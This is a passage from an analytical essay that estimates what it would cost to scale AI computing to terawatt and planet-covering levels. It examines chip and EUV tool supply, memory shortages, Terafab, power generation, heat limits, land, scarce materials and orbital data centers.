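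| Learning rate, chips | Learning rate, buildings and power | 1 terawatt | All land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $44 trillion | $264,000 trillion |
| 0% | 10% | $41 trillion | $197,000 trillion |
| 10% | 10% | $33 trillion | $54,000 trillion |
| 20% | 10% | $28 trillion | $24,000 trillion |

Learning reduces the cost of a terawatt only moderately, because reaching that scale takes so few doublings. The estimate for all land falls by a factor of 11 between the first row and the last. With a 20 percent learning rate for chips, buildings and power equipment make up nearly three-quarters of the cost, compared with a third today, so further savings would have to come mostly from construction. If construction also had a 20 percent learning rate, covering all land would cost about $9,600 trillion, which is still 76 years of world GDP. The calculation ignores replacement chips, which would add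 to experience but also to the total cost.

For chips, the record so far fits the rows with a zero better than the others. The ladder is in watts, and the chip industry's progress mostly shows up as more computing from each watt, which buyers will pay more for. Bernstein credits a Vera Rubin rack with 3.5 times the 8-bit computing speed of the Blackwell rack before it. The whole data center costs $13.2 million per Vera Rubin rack, 2.2 times the $5.9 million per Blackwell rack in Bernstein's 2025 estimate. Computing per dollar therefore rose by more than half between the two generations, even though the price of a gigawatt also went up.

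So better chips increase how much computing a covered Earth could do, but they don't make covering it much cheaper. They also let anyone who needs only a fixed amount of computing build less.

### Scarcity in the short run

An experience curve doesn't account for what happens when orders grow faster than factory capacity. Memory is the clearest current example. Morgan Stanley prices a Vera Rubin rack at $7.8 million, including $2 million for memory, up 435 percent on the previous generation, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. Bernstein puts the rack at $9.1 million because it expects memory prices to rise further. It thinks the newest high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to an AI chip, could triple in price to $53 a gigabyte in 2027, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Memory and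 storage would then account for about $11 billion of the $47 billion cost of a gigawatt. In the 2025 estimate, memory makers received little more than $1 billion.

Buyers accept such prices because waiting costs them more. Dwarkesh gives the example of gas turbines. The three largest manufacturers expect to earn about $100 billion from 100 gigawatts of turbines over five years, or $1 billion per gigawatt. They are reluctant to expand because earlier booms left them with factories they didn't need. If hyperscalers paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the manufacturers' capital spending at the current rate. On Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of chips costs its owner about $500 million a month whether or not it has power, so paying double for the turbines would pay for itself if they arrived two months sooner.

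High prices of this kind should be temporary, because they fund new factories that increase supply and bring prices down. But a buildout that kept accelerating would cause new shortages, and the price of a gigawatt could stay above the experience curve for as long as the acceleration lasts. Huang's figure of $80 billion to $100 billion would be nearly double the present price. At $100 billion a gigawatt, a terawatt would cost $100 trillion, most of a year's world output.

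### What a dollar means when machines do the work

The money spent on a data center goes to workers and to the owners of scarce things, such as patents, mines and land. In an industrial explosion, robots would make the chips, the buildings and more robots, so wages would shrink toward zero. The owners would still be paid, and how much they received would depend more on competition and law than on how hard the data center was to build.

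Much of the price of AI chips is the designer's margin. In Bernstein's 2025 breakdown, Nvidia's processors account for 39 percent of the $35 billion cost of a gigawatt, or about $14 billion, while the foundry that manufactures them gets $1.1 billion. Nvidia has other costs, including research and memory, but a more competitive market could cut the price by billions without changing the silicon, energy or machines used to make the chips. Bernstein estimates that switching to custom chips, whose designers take a margin of about 50 percent instead of Nvidia's 70, would save 19 percent of the total cost.

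Comparisons with GDP become unreliable too. GDP would include the new data centers, and if output grew a thousandfold, the $264,000 trillion cost of covering all land would equal about two years of output. "2025 prices" would also be hard to define in an economy that made mostly things nobody bought in 2025.

The cost of holding equipment would rise if automated factories could double their number every year. Anyone who used machines to build a data center would give up the 100 percent annual return from having them build more machines, so r in the capital recovery formula would be 1. For chips with a five-year life, the factor would then be 32 ÷ 31, or 1.03. Hardware that cost $30 billion would have to earn $31 billion a year, compared with about $7 billion now. Even if the purchase price fell a long way, the chips might still be too expensive for all but the most valuable work.

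Physical quantities avoid most of these problems. A gigawatt site needs a certain number of wafers, tons of copper and steel, square kilometers and machine-hours, regardless of who owns them or what the owners charge. Better designs change those amounts, but a rise in Nvidia's margin does not. Measuring in physical quantities also makes it easier to see limits that money can't remove. Solar panels on all land would yield about 6,000 terawatts, however much was spent on them. But physical quantities aren't enough to determine whether a field is worth more under solar panels or wheat. People would still need prices, or some other way to decide.

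## Can chip production grow that much?

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced processors that AI data centers use, and it depends on machines that only one company sells. A shortage at either firm, or at the few companies that make memory, would limit the buildout no matter how much the hyperscalers were willing to spend.

### From wafer to finished chip

Chips start as wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon about 30 centimeters across. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time, in thousands of steps that can take months. The fab draws each layer by lithography, in which a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and then projects the pattern of a mask, a kind of stencil, onto it. Other machines deposit or remove material along the pattern.

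The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, because light of a shorter wavelength can draw thinner lines. In the 3-nanometer generation used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, a wafer has about 70 patterned layers, and EUV tools draw about 20 of them. The fab then tests the chips and discards the bad ones. The share that work is called the yield, and a new fab can need a year or two of trial runs to raise it to a profitable level.

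A processor does no useful work while it waits for data, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked and connected to the processor by a very wide link. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, estimates that one of the newest stacks delivers 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of the processor's edge would deliver at most about a twentieth of that. But a wafer made into HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as one made into ordinary DRAM.

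The last step is packaging, in which a manufacturer mounts processors and memory stacks side by side on a base that wires them together. Packaging was the main bottleneck a few years ago, but it is much simpler than making the chips, and suppliers expanded it fairly quickly.

### How many wafers?

Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers of the 3-nanometer generation, 6,000 of the older 5-nanometer generation and 170,000 of DRAM. Processing these wafers takes about 2 million EUV exposures, each covering a whole wafer.

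The table scales these figures up to larger buildouts, so the columns for a terawatt and for all land are extrapolations that assume 2026 technology. The figure for current 3-nanometer wafer output is a round guess by Dwarkesh Patel in the same conversation. The DRAM figure is the sum of estimates for Samsung and SK hynix in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*, and leaves out smaller producers.

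| | 1 gigawatt | 1 terawatt | All land | Present output per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer wafers | 55,000 | 55 million | 330 billion | 1.8 million |
| DRAM wafers | 170,000 | 170 million | 1 trillion | 15 million |
| EUV exposures | 2 million | 2 billion | 12 trillion | 160 million |

A terawatt would take about 30 years of present 3-nanometer output and 12 years of the two companies' DRAM output, with nothing left for phones or PCs. Covering all land would take 180,000 years of 3-nanometer output. Laid side by side, the 1.4 trillion wafers needed would cover about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of South Korea.

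These ratios will change as chips do. For example, a design that draws more power from the same area of silicon needs fewer wafers per gigawatt. But no plausible change of that kind would close a 180,000-fold gap.

### The machines that only ASML makes

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV tools. Patel expects these tools to become the tightest limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He assumes that one exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

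75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools per gigawatt a year

He rounds this to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools in early 2026, and he expected ASML's output to reach about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to 700 tools, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Meeting Sam Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week for OpenAI would take a quarter of that output.

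ASML's plans have since exceeded that forecast. ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV tools in 2026, planned to add 30 percent to that capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* reports that ASML is now considering perhaps a dozen more. If output then stayed at that level until 2030, the ceiling would rise from 200 gigawatts a year to about 220.

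The estimate depends more on the assumed speed of the tools than on their number. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives the current model's rating as 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. At that speed, 700 tools could supply more than 600 gigawatts a year. Patel's speed is probably closer to what fabs achieve now, because older tools are slower and difficult layers need more light than the rating assumes. He also leaves out future improvements for simplicity, so 200 gigawatts is a cautious estimate of the ceiling.

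If chips last five years, steady production of 200 gigawatts a year would maintain a terawatt of AI capacity. The tools already planned could therefore support the ladder's third level in the 2030s, but they would make almost no other advanced chips. Maintaining 6,000 terawatts would require 4.2 million tools, which ASML would need 38,000 years to build at 110 a year. Metal does not limit production of these tools, since at 180 tons each they would weigh about 750 million tons, less than half of the world's annual steel output.

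### Why ASML can't simply build more

An EUV tool makes its light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser. Mirrors focus the light, because lenses would absorb it, while the mask and the wafer move quickly in opposite directions. Successive layers of the chip have to line up to within about 3 nanometers. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors from many extremely thin layers, and a defect in any layer can ruin the mirror. Patel thinks each tool needs about 18 mirrors, so Zeiss makes only about a thousand a year, and he guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the company know how to make them.

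In his August conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel said that Zeiss had only recently accepted that it would need to make enough mirrors for 100 tools a year by the end of the decade. But ASML's chief executive said in October that Zeiss was not the limiting factor, and JPMorgan's analysts left a meeting with ASML's finance chief believing that the limit was assembly speed, according to Sterling's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*.

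Both accounts could be true, because Zeiss may have enough capacity for 110 tools and far too little for 300. Assembly should be the easier problem, since ASML can speed it up by adding cleanrooms and trained staff, but the first phase of its new Dutch campus will not open until 2029 (Jacob 2026, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*).

ASML's earlier plans are a reason for caution about its new ones. Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand* reported that ASML intended to have capacity for 90 EUV tools a year by 2025 or 2026. ASML shipped 44 in 2025. Weak orders may explain much of the shortfall, but they are also a reason the company hesitates to build ahead of demand.

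Fabs could also avoid EUV. Older deep-ultraviolet machines can make 7-nanometer chips by exposing the finest layers several times, as Chinese fabs do, and ASML can build about 130 of the most suitable kind in 2026. Patel doubts this would help much. Large models run on many chips at once, and weaker chips have to pass more data between them, which is slow. He points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, far more than the gain in raw arithmetic speed. But fabs make both generations with essentially the same process, so the improvement came from design, and a new 7-nanometer chip could use some of the same design changes.

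This alternative matters more for covering the Earth than it does for today's developers. The ladder is measured in watts, so sufficiently desperate developers could still fill the land with worse chips, though they would get less computing.

### Does $6 billion really lead to $1 trillion?

Dwarkesh Patel finds it hard to believe that such a small industry could hold back such a large one. He estimates that $6 billion of factory spending, more than half of it on tools, pays for the capacity to make a gigawatt of chips every year. He assumes that each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year. Over five years, the first gigawatt earns for five years, the next for four, and so on:

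(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × $100 billion = $1.5 trillion

With so much to gain, he argues, someone will find a way to make more mirrors.

The assumed revenue is too high for now. According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic has earned at most $50 billion per gigawatt, which halves the total to $750 billion. The fab would also take at least two years to build, so in the first five years after the money is spent, it would produce three gigawatts of chips. Those chips would run for a total of six gigawatt-years and earn $300 billion.

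The comparison with $6 billion also leaves out most of the capital. At the earlier figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, three gigawatts of data centers cost about $132 billion. The investors as a group would therefore put in $138 billion to get $300 billion of revenue, before paying for electricity, staff and research. That is an excellent return, but it is about two to one, not the 250 to one that Dwarkesh Patel's arithmetic suggests. Companies without a leading model would do worse. Renting out the same computing at the going rate of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year would bring in only about $75 billion over the same period, though the chips would continue to bring in revenue afterwards.

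His argument does show that buyers could afford to pay much more for the scarcest parts. ASML received $4.59 billion for 17 EUV tools between July and September, or $270 million each. The 3.5 tools needed to make a gigawatt of chips a year cost less than $1 billion, and they last for a decade or more. Doubling their price would barely change the cost of a data center. Dylan Patel thinks anyone who could get a tool for $400 million should hold on to it and resell it for over $1 billion.

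Most of the gain from a new tool goes to companies far down the supply chain, while ASML and Zeiss bear the risk of expanding. If ASML builds a factory and orders then collapse, OpenAI does not cover the loss. Patel adds that each supplier plans for less demand than its customers forecast. The developers know how much computing they want, Nvidia plans for a little less, and some component makers plan for half.

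ASML has begun to pass more of the risk to its customers. It now demands down payments that its finance chief calls "enough to hurt" customers who cancel, and it has negotiated higher prices that will take full effect from 2028. But it doesn't seem short of money. Jacobs (2026), in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*, puts ASML's capital spending for 2026 at about $2.2 billion, and the company spent €1.1 billion buying back its own shares in the second quarter alone.

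Dylan Patel agreed that giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand "would change things". But someone would have to do the same for every other supplier near its limit, and he doesn't expect that to happen before 2029.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Chip manufacturers respond slowly to demand, as the recent history of memory shows. Memory manufacturers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. According to Patel, it was clear by 2024 that AI models would soon need far more memory, because a model that reasons at length keeps a growing record of what it has processed. Prices took about a year to reflect this, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. Since a fab takes two years to build, he expects little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028, about four years after the need became clear.

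In the meantime, AI companies have been outbidding other buyers for memory. Patel estimated early in 2026 that memory would take about 30 percent of the largest technology companies' capital spending that year. He also estimated that the cost of the DRAM in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to $150. Makers of cheap phones are hit harder, because memory is a larger share of their costs and their margins are thinner. HBM makes the competition worse, because each gigabyte made for an AI chip means three or four fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory for consumers.

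The memory shortage comes from a lack of cleanrooms to put tools in, not a lack of EUV tools, and some memory makers have resorted to buying old factories. This makes it less likely that chip production has a single bottleneck that one large investment could remove. If the memory makers build enough fabs by 2028, they will need EUV tools just when Patel expects those to run short.

### Terafab, announced and actual

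Elon Musk proposes to expand chip production with Terafab, a joint venture of Tesla and SpaceX that would make and package processors and memory in one place in Texas. Its stated aim is a terawatt of computing a year (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*, 2026), which is 20 times what Altman wants for OpenAI. In the table, the forecasts by SemiAnalysis and the state of construction come from Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* (2026), and the total investment comes from Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026).

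| | Announced or reported target | Actual, or outside forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 million wafers a month after 2032; 1 terawatt a year eventually | No chips so far |
| Volume production | Second half of 2028 | Mid-2030 (SemiAnalysis) |
| Investment | $55 billion, possibly $119 billion | $16.8 billion planned for the first phase |
| Main site | 100 million square feet | Foundation work in September 2026 |

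Terafab's target of a million wafers a month falls far short of its target of a terawatt a year, which would take 19 million wafers a month. About 700,000 of the million wafers would be memory, enough for 49 gigawatts a year at Patel's ratio. The other 300,000 would be logic, enough for about 59 gigawatts. Because memory is the limit, Terafab would supply about 50 gigawatts a year after 2032.

The $119 billion budget is too small even for 50 gigawatts a year. At Dwarkesh Patel's figure of $6 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $300 billion, and the budget would pay for only about 20 gigawatts. Fifty gigawatts would also need 175 EUV tools, more than ASML plans to make for all its customers in 2028. Musk has put "big error bars" on the schedule. He has built large factories quickly before, and Patel thinks he could build a cleanroom quickly too. Learning to make advanced chips is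 harder, which is why Terafab plans to use Intel's manufacturing process.

Plans by experienced manufacturers are smaller but more credible. SK hynix makes about 550,000 DRAM wafers a month and aims for about a million by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase alone would provide enough DRAM for 32 gigawatts a year.

### Would chips hold back an industrial explosion?

All these forecasts assume that people run the factories. In his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, modeled an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. He found that it could double roughly every year with current production methods. Some readers objected that chip production could not keep up. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the physical capital the economy must reproduce, and that investors can make up for long lead times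 by building more capacity.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the economy doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build. Investors then have to pay for each fab when the economy is an eighth of the size it will be when the fab opens. Spending $6 billion on fab capacity for a gigawatt of chips a year would be as heavy a burden as spending $48 billion at the later date. That is roughly the cost of a data center, which a rapidly growing economy could afford. Once growth is steady, a long lead time makes chips more expensive but doesn't prevent their production.

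The objectors are more convincing about how the economy would get there. They argue that a very complex industry may not be able to turn extra money into output, at least for the first few doublings. Even an input that is a small share of cost can hold up production. EUV tools account for about 2 percent of the cost of a gigawatt, but nobody can make the chips without them. Customers ask ASML for more machines every day, yet its planned growth is 30 percent a year, which means doubling every 2.6 years.

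Binder's model can't show whether chip production can grow that much, because it divides the economy into 71 broad sectors and doesn't report chipmaking separately. He tested construction delays of about six months for buildings and one month for equipment, as well as longer delays. For comparison, buyers wait more than a year for an EUV lithography tool. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't investigated chip production in detail and that a chipmaking bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector.

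In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer estimates that AI doing all computer-based office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity only from 14 percent a year to 17 or 18 percent, even with humanoid robots, though he calls this a guess. He argues that fabs are already highly automated, and that better analysis can't remove the months a wafer spends in production or the need to run real wafers to find out why chips fail.

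That estimate already looks too low. If ASML delivers what it plans, the world's stock of EUV tools will grow by about 25 percent a year through 2028, even without AGI. Chip output may grow more slowly because newer chips need more EUV exposures, but high demand has evidently increased growth more than he thought AGI would.

He also says he would change his mind if, for example, ASML went from making 65 tools a year to more than 200 within two years. That would be strong evidence for Binder, because it would mean the obstacles were mainly organization and money. A large advance payment to Zeiss would be a more direct test. If mirror output then doubled within a year or two, the objectors would be wrong about the hardest part of the supply chain. If doubling took five years, Binder's model would need a much longer delay for chips.

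Terafab will test whether a newcomer with plenty of money and the latest AI can shorten the year or two that fabs usually need to reach a good yield. China offers another test, because its companies are trying to reproduce the whole supply chain themselves. Patel expects them to have working EUV tools by 2030 but not to make many. ASML took five to seven years to get from that stage to mass production. If AI engineers can help Chinese firms do it in two, ASML's slow growth is a poor guide to how fast an automated economy could make chips.

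## How much energy, land and material would it take?

Chips use electricity as long as they run, so more chips require more power plants. World electricity demand was 31,779 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Argus Media. That is an average of 3.6 terawatts. Data centers, including those that do no AI work, used 788 terawatt-hours, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026). That is an average of 90 gigawatts, or 2.5 percent of world demand.

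The table compares each level of the ladder with world electricity demand and with total world energy use, which is roughly 19 terawatts. It assumes the computers always draw full power.

| Power for AI | Compared with world electricity | Compared with world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 100 gigawatts | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 terawatt | 28% | 5% |
| 18 terawatts | 5 times | 95% |
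| 100 terawatts | 28 times | 5 times |
| 6,000 terawatts | 1,650 times | 300 times |

### Power up to a terawatt

Dylan Patel estimates that the world could make at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, counting only the power the servers use. Including cooling and electrical losses, running them would take about 250 gigawatts of new power supply every year, plus some spare capacity for maintenance. The three manufacturers of the most efficient gas turbines can together make about 60 gigawatts of turbines a year, and data centers would get only part of that.

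Patel still thinks power will be easier to expand than chips, because many other machines can generate it, including converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. He expects each to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade, and all of them together to supply hundreds. The best gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, but Patel thinks buyers could accept $3,500 for less efficient options, because doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 only from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

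The existing grid also has some spare capacity. American utilities keep enough plants to meet demand on the hottest days of the year, so about a fifth of a roughly one-terawatt system sits idle most of the time. If batteries covered the few hours of peak demand, data centers could use up to 200 gigawatts without new power plants, though regulators would have to allow it.

Workers may be scarcer than generators. About 5,000 people worked at the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site at its peak. At that ratio, building 250 gigawatts a year would take about a million workers, which is more than the number of electricians in the United States. Patel calls labor a huge constraint and expects companies to move much of the work to Asian factories, which would ship rows of servers with the wiring and plumbing installed.

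He thinks the world could eventually add a terawatt of power a year from all sources. That would be enough for the third level of the ladder, but at that rate it would take 18 years to reach 18 terawatts and 6,000 years to reach 6,000.

### Why most plans for the upper levels use sunlight

Damon Binder, who modeled the growth of an economy run by robots, also designed a power system for it. He rules out wind and hydropower because neither can grow large enough. He rejects fossil fuels because they are finite and emit carbon dioxide, fission because reactors are large and slow to build, and fusion because it would probably be even slower to build and nobody has made it work commercially.

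Binder puts the world's fossil fuel reserves at about a trillion tons of carbon. If each ton yields 40 gigajoules of heat and power plants turn half of that into electricity, the reserves would run one terawatt of AI for over 600 years, 18 terawatts for 35 years, 100 terawatts for six years, and 6,000 terawatts for 39 days. Burning them all would emit about 3.7 trillion tons of carbon dioxide, roughly a century of emissions at the present rate.

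Given these numbers, fossil fuel can't be a permanent supply, but it could still power much of the growth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* suggests that pressure to grow quickly during an industrial explosion might lead to aggressive use of oil and gas on Earth first. An economy that doubled every year would go from using 18 terawatts to 100 in two and a half years, well before the reserves ran out, though the damage to the climate would last much longer.

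Binder's case against fission is weaker. Reactors take about ten years to build now, but he assumes that robots could build an aluminum smelter in about five weeks, and he doesn't explain why they would be so much slower at building reactors. Nuclear plants also need far less land than solar farms. The Palo Verde plant in Arizona occupies 4,000 acres and can generate about four gigawatts. That is about 1,000 acres per gigawatt, a twentieth of what Casey Handmer's solar design needs.

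Fuel is a bigger problem. A conventional reactor needs roughly 200 tons of natural uranium to supply a gigawatt for a year. Running 18 terawatts would therefore take 3.6 million tons a year, and known recoverable deposits hold about 8 million, just over two years' supply. Breeder reactors, which turn the otherwise unusable part of the uranium into fuel, could make this supply last at least fifty times as long, and the oceans contain far more uranium than these deposits. Fusion would need even less fuel. But at the largest scale of buildout, any of these sources would overheat the planet.

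### The heat limit

Computers turn electricity into heat, and if that electricity comes from coal, uranium or fusion, the heat is new to the Earth's surface. Spreading it over the whole surface, oceans included, gives

6,000 terawatts ÷ 510 million square kilometers ≈ 12 watts per square meter

For comparison, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates in its 2021 assessment that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps an extra 3.9 watts per square meter and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. Twelve watts per square meter is about three times as much, and would cause about 9°C of warming if warming rose in proportion.

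Even this is too low, because power plants also release waste heat. A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so generating 6,000 terawatts of electricity would release 18,000 terawatts of heat, or 35 watts per square meter. That is nine times the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, and far too much to estimate the warming by simple scaling. Generating 100 terawatts with the same reactors would release 0.6 watts per square meter, enough for roughly half a degree of warming. The heat limit therefore leaves room for a nuclear buildout several times larger than today's entire energy system, but not for a petawatt (1,000 terawatts). This heating would stop when the plants shut down, whereas carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat long after it is emitted.

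Solar panels mostly use energy that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so how much they warm the planet depends on what they cover. A sunny place might receive 200 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. Pale desert sand might reflect 35 percent and absorb 130 watts, while a dark panel that reflects 10 percent absorbs 180. An efficient panel could turn 40 of those watts into electricity, which the computers turn back into heat. The planet therefore gains 50 watts of heat for every 40 the chips use, while a reactor supplying the same chips would add 120. Over a forest that reflects 15 percent, panels would add only 10 watts.

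Covering all land with solar panels would warm the planet substantially. If land receives an average of 180 watts of sunlight per square meter and panels cut its reflectivity from 25 to 10 percent, it would absorb an extra 27 watts per square meter. Averaged over the whole planet, that is about 8 watts per square meter, or about twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The real number would be somewhat lower because clouds already stop some reflected light from escaping, and engineers could reduce it further by making panels that reflect the infrared light they can't use. Even so, warming would limit how much solar power could be built. Panels would warm the planet most in pale deserts, which is also where they would do the least damage to living things.

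The panels would also concentrate heat. In Handmer's design, a few acres of computers release a gigawatt of heat that would otherwise have warmed 20,000 acres. A continent of such sites could change local winds and rainfall in ways that a global average would not show.

### How much land?

Handmer's one-gigawatt site covers about 81 square kilometers, so it yields 12 watts per square meter. At that yield, all the world's land would supply about 1,800 terawatts. Binder's figure for the same area is 6,000 terawatts, 3.2 times as much.

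Neither figure is a peak. Solar companies usually quote the power a panel would produce in full sun, so TaiyangNews' *Ember* could report a record 647 gigawatts of new panels in 2025, even though solar generation that year rose by an average of only about 73 gigawatts. Handmer's gigawatt is a constant supply, day and night. Binder also averages over day and night, starting from 200 watts of sunlight at a good site:

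200 watts × 25% panel efficiency × 80% after dust, heat and other losses = 40 watts per square meter

If he had counted peak power instead, covering all land would give more than 30,000 terawatts.

Part of the gap comes from storage. Binder's 40 watts per square meter is the panels' output before losses in batteries and power lines, and data centers also need power at night. His iron-air batteries are cheap to make but return only about 55 percent of the energy put into them. Elsewhere in his calculations, he allows about 35 percent more panel area for each watt of constant supply, which lowers the yield to 30 watts per square meter and the total for all land to about 4,400 terawatts. Sending the power 1,000 kilometers lowers the total to about 3,900 terawatts.

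Most of the remaining difference between Binder's and Handmer's figures probably comes from the empty ground between panels. Binder assumes a thin plastic film rolled flat over all of the land. A conventional solar farm has rows of tilted panels, spaced so that they don't shade each other, and the panels might cover 40 to 50 percent of the site. With 21 percent efficiency and Binder's other assumptions, such a farm would yield 13 to 17 watts per square meter before storage losses. Handmer doesn't list his assumptions, but he mentions adding extra panels for bad weather, and a small allowance for that would lower the yield to his figure of 12 watts per square meter.

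| Power for AI | Land at 12 watts per m² | Land at 40 watts per m² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 81 km² | 25 km² |
| 100 gigawatts | 8,100 km² | 2,500 km² |
| 1 terawatt | 81,000 km² (0.05% of all land) | 25,000 km² (0.02%) |
| 18 terawatts | 1.5 million km² (1%) | 450,000 km² (0.3%) |
| 100 terawatts | 8.1 million km² (5%) | 2.5 million km² (1.7%) |
| 6,000 terawatts | 490 million km² (330%) | 150 million km² (100%) |

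The top level would not fit on the Earth's land with today's solar farms. Covering all the land with them would generate about 1,800 terawatts, and probably less, because much of the land is not very sunny.

The lower levels in the same table look easy. Even at 12 watts per square meter, 100 terawatts, or five times present energy use, would fit inside the Sahara. That is about 5 percent of the Earth's land, so anyone who wants to cover the Earth has to explain what the other 95 percent would be for.

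### Materials

Binder also compares the materials his power system would need with the world's reserves and resources. Reserves are deposits that miners could profitably extract today, while resources also include known deposits that are too low-grade or too difficult to mine at current prices. The table shows the scarcest elements, in millions of tons, and all four columns of requirements are extrapolations.

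| Element | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1 petawatt | 6 petawatts | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 or less | Not given |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | At least 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 74 | 6.0 | Not given |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | At least 350 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | At least 2,000 |
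| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |

At 18 terawatts, the system would stay within known reserves of every material. Cesium would come closest to running out, with a third of reserves used. By 100 terawatts, the system would need more cesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Both elements are used in perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light so well that a solar panel needs a layer only half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. Iodine is abundant in seawater, but getting it from there would cost more. Cesium is harder to find, but Binder thinks engineers could design a perovskite without it. They could also go back to silicon panels, which need neither element but take more energy to make.

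At about half a petawatt, the buildout would need more tin than there is in reserves, and at a slightly larger scale the same would be true of nickel. Most of the nickel goes into batteries, so using batteries without nickel would avoid most of that demand.

Binder says copper becomes a limit only once panels cover most of the land, but his table suggests this would happen sooner. The design uses about 0.88 million tons of copper per terawatt, so it would exhaust reserves at 1.1 petawatts and known resources at 1.7, when panels covered less than a third of the land. His statement holds only if miners find another 3.8 billion tons. Aluminum could replace much of the copper, as it already does in long-distance power lines. The cables would have to be thicker because aluminum conducts less well, but it is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust.

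The requirements cover only the power system, not the data centers. They also assume good recycling. Binder designs the panels and batteries to last one year, because a fast-growing economy would gain little from durable ones. At one petawatt, losing even 5 percent of the copper at each replacement would require 44 million tons of new copper a year, nearly twice what the world's mines now produce.

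At most of the scales considered here, scarce elements would force engineers to change the design but would not stop the buildout. Near the largest scales, engineers would have to change several parts of the design at once.

### Farmland and ecosystems

Farming takes up about a third of the world's land, roughly 16 million square kilometers for crops and 32 million for grazing. A buildout of 100 terawatts could avoid all of this land by staying in deserts. But it might still use farmland, which is flat, close to roads and power lines, and cheap enough for developers to outbid farmers.

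Handmer considers moving land from intensive farming to solar power a clear gain for the environment, but his argument doesn't extend to covering the whole planet. He was writing about synthetic fuel, and he thinks 2 billion acres would be enough to supply everyone on Earth with oil and gas at the American level. That is about 5 percent of the land, which leaves plenty of space for farms and wilderness.

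Food might be the easier loss to replace. Eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts of food energy. If factories could turn electricity into food at only 5 percent efficiency, feeding everyone would take 16 terawatts, a tiny share of what a covered Earth would generate. Nobody makes staple foods this way at scale, so the factories would have to be built before the farmland was covered.

Ecosystems have no such substitute. Grass can grow and sheep can graze between the rows of a conventional solar farm, but very little would grow under Binder's film, which he compares to the plastic mulch that farmers spread over soil. Covering all land would destroy nearly every habitat outside the oceans. Land plants hold about 450 billion tons of carbon, and clearing them could release nearly half as much carbon as burning all fossil fuel reserves.

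The film would weigh about 15 billion tons and contain more than 20 times as much plastic as the world makes in a year. Its perovskite contains water-soluble lead, probably more than a gram per square meter. A torn sheet would leak some of the lead into the soil, and the operators would have to collect and replace every sheet each year.

### Moving the computers to orbit

Elon Musk's alternative is to put data centers in orbit instead of on land. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a constellation of up to a million data center satellites (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). *Green light for Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that SpaceX hopes to launch the first satellite in the third quarter of 2027. The company must have one working by November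 2033 or lose the license.

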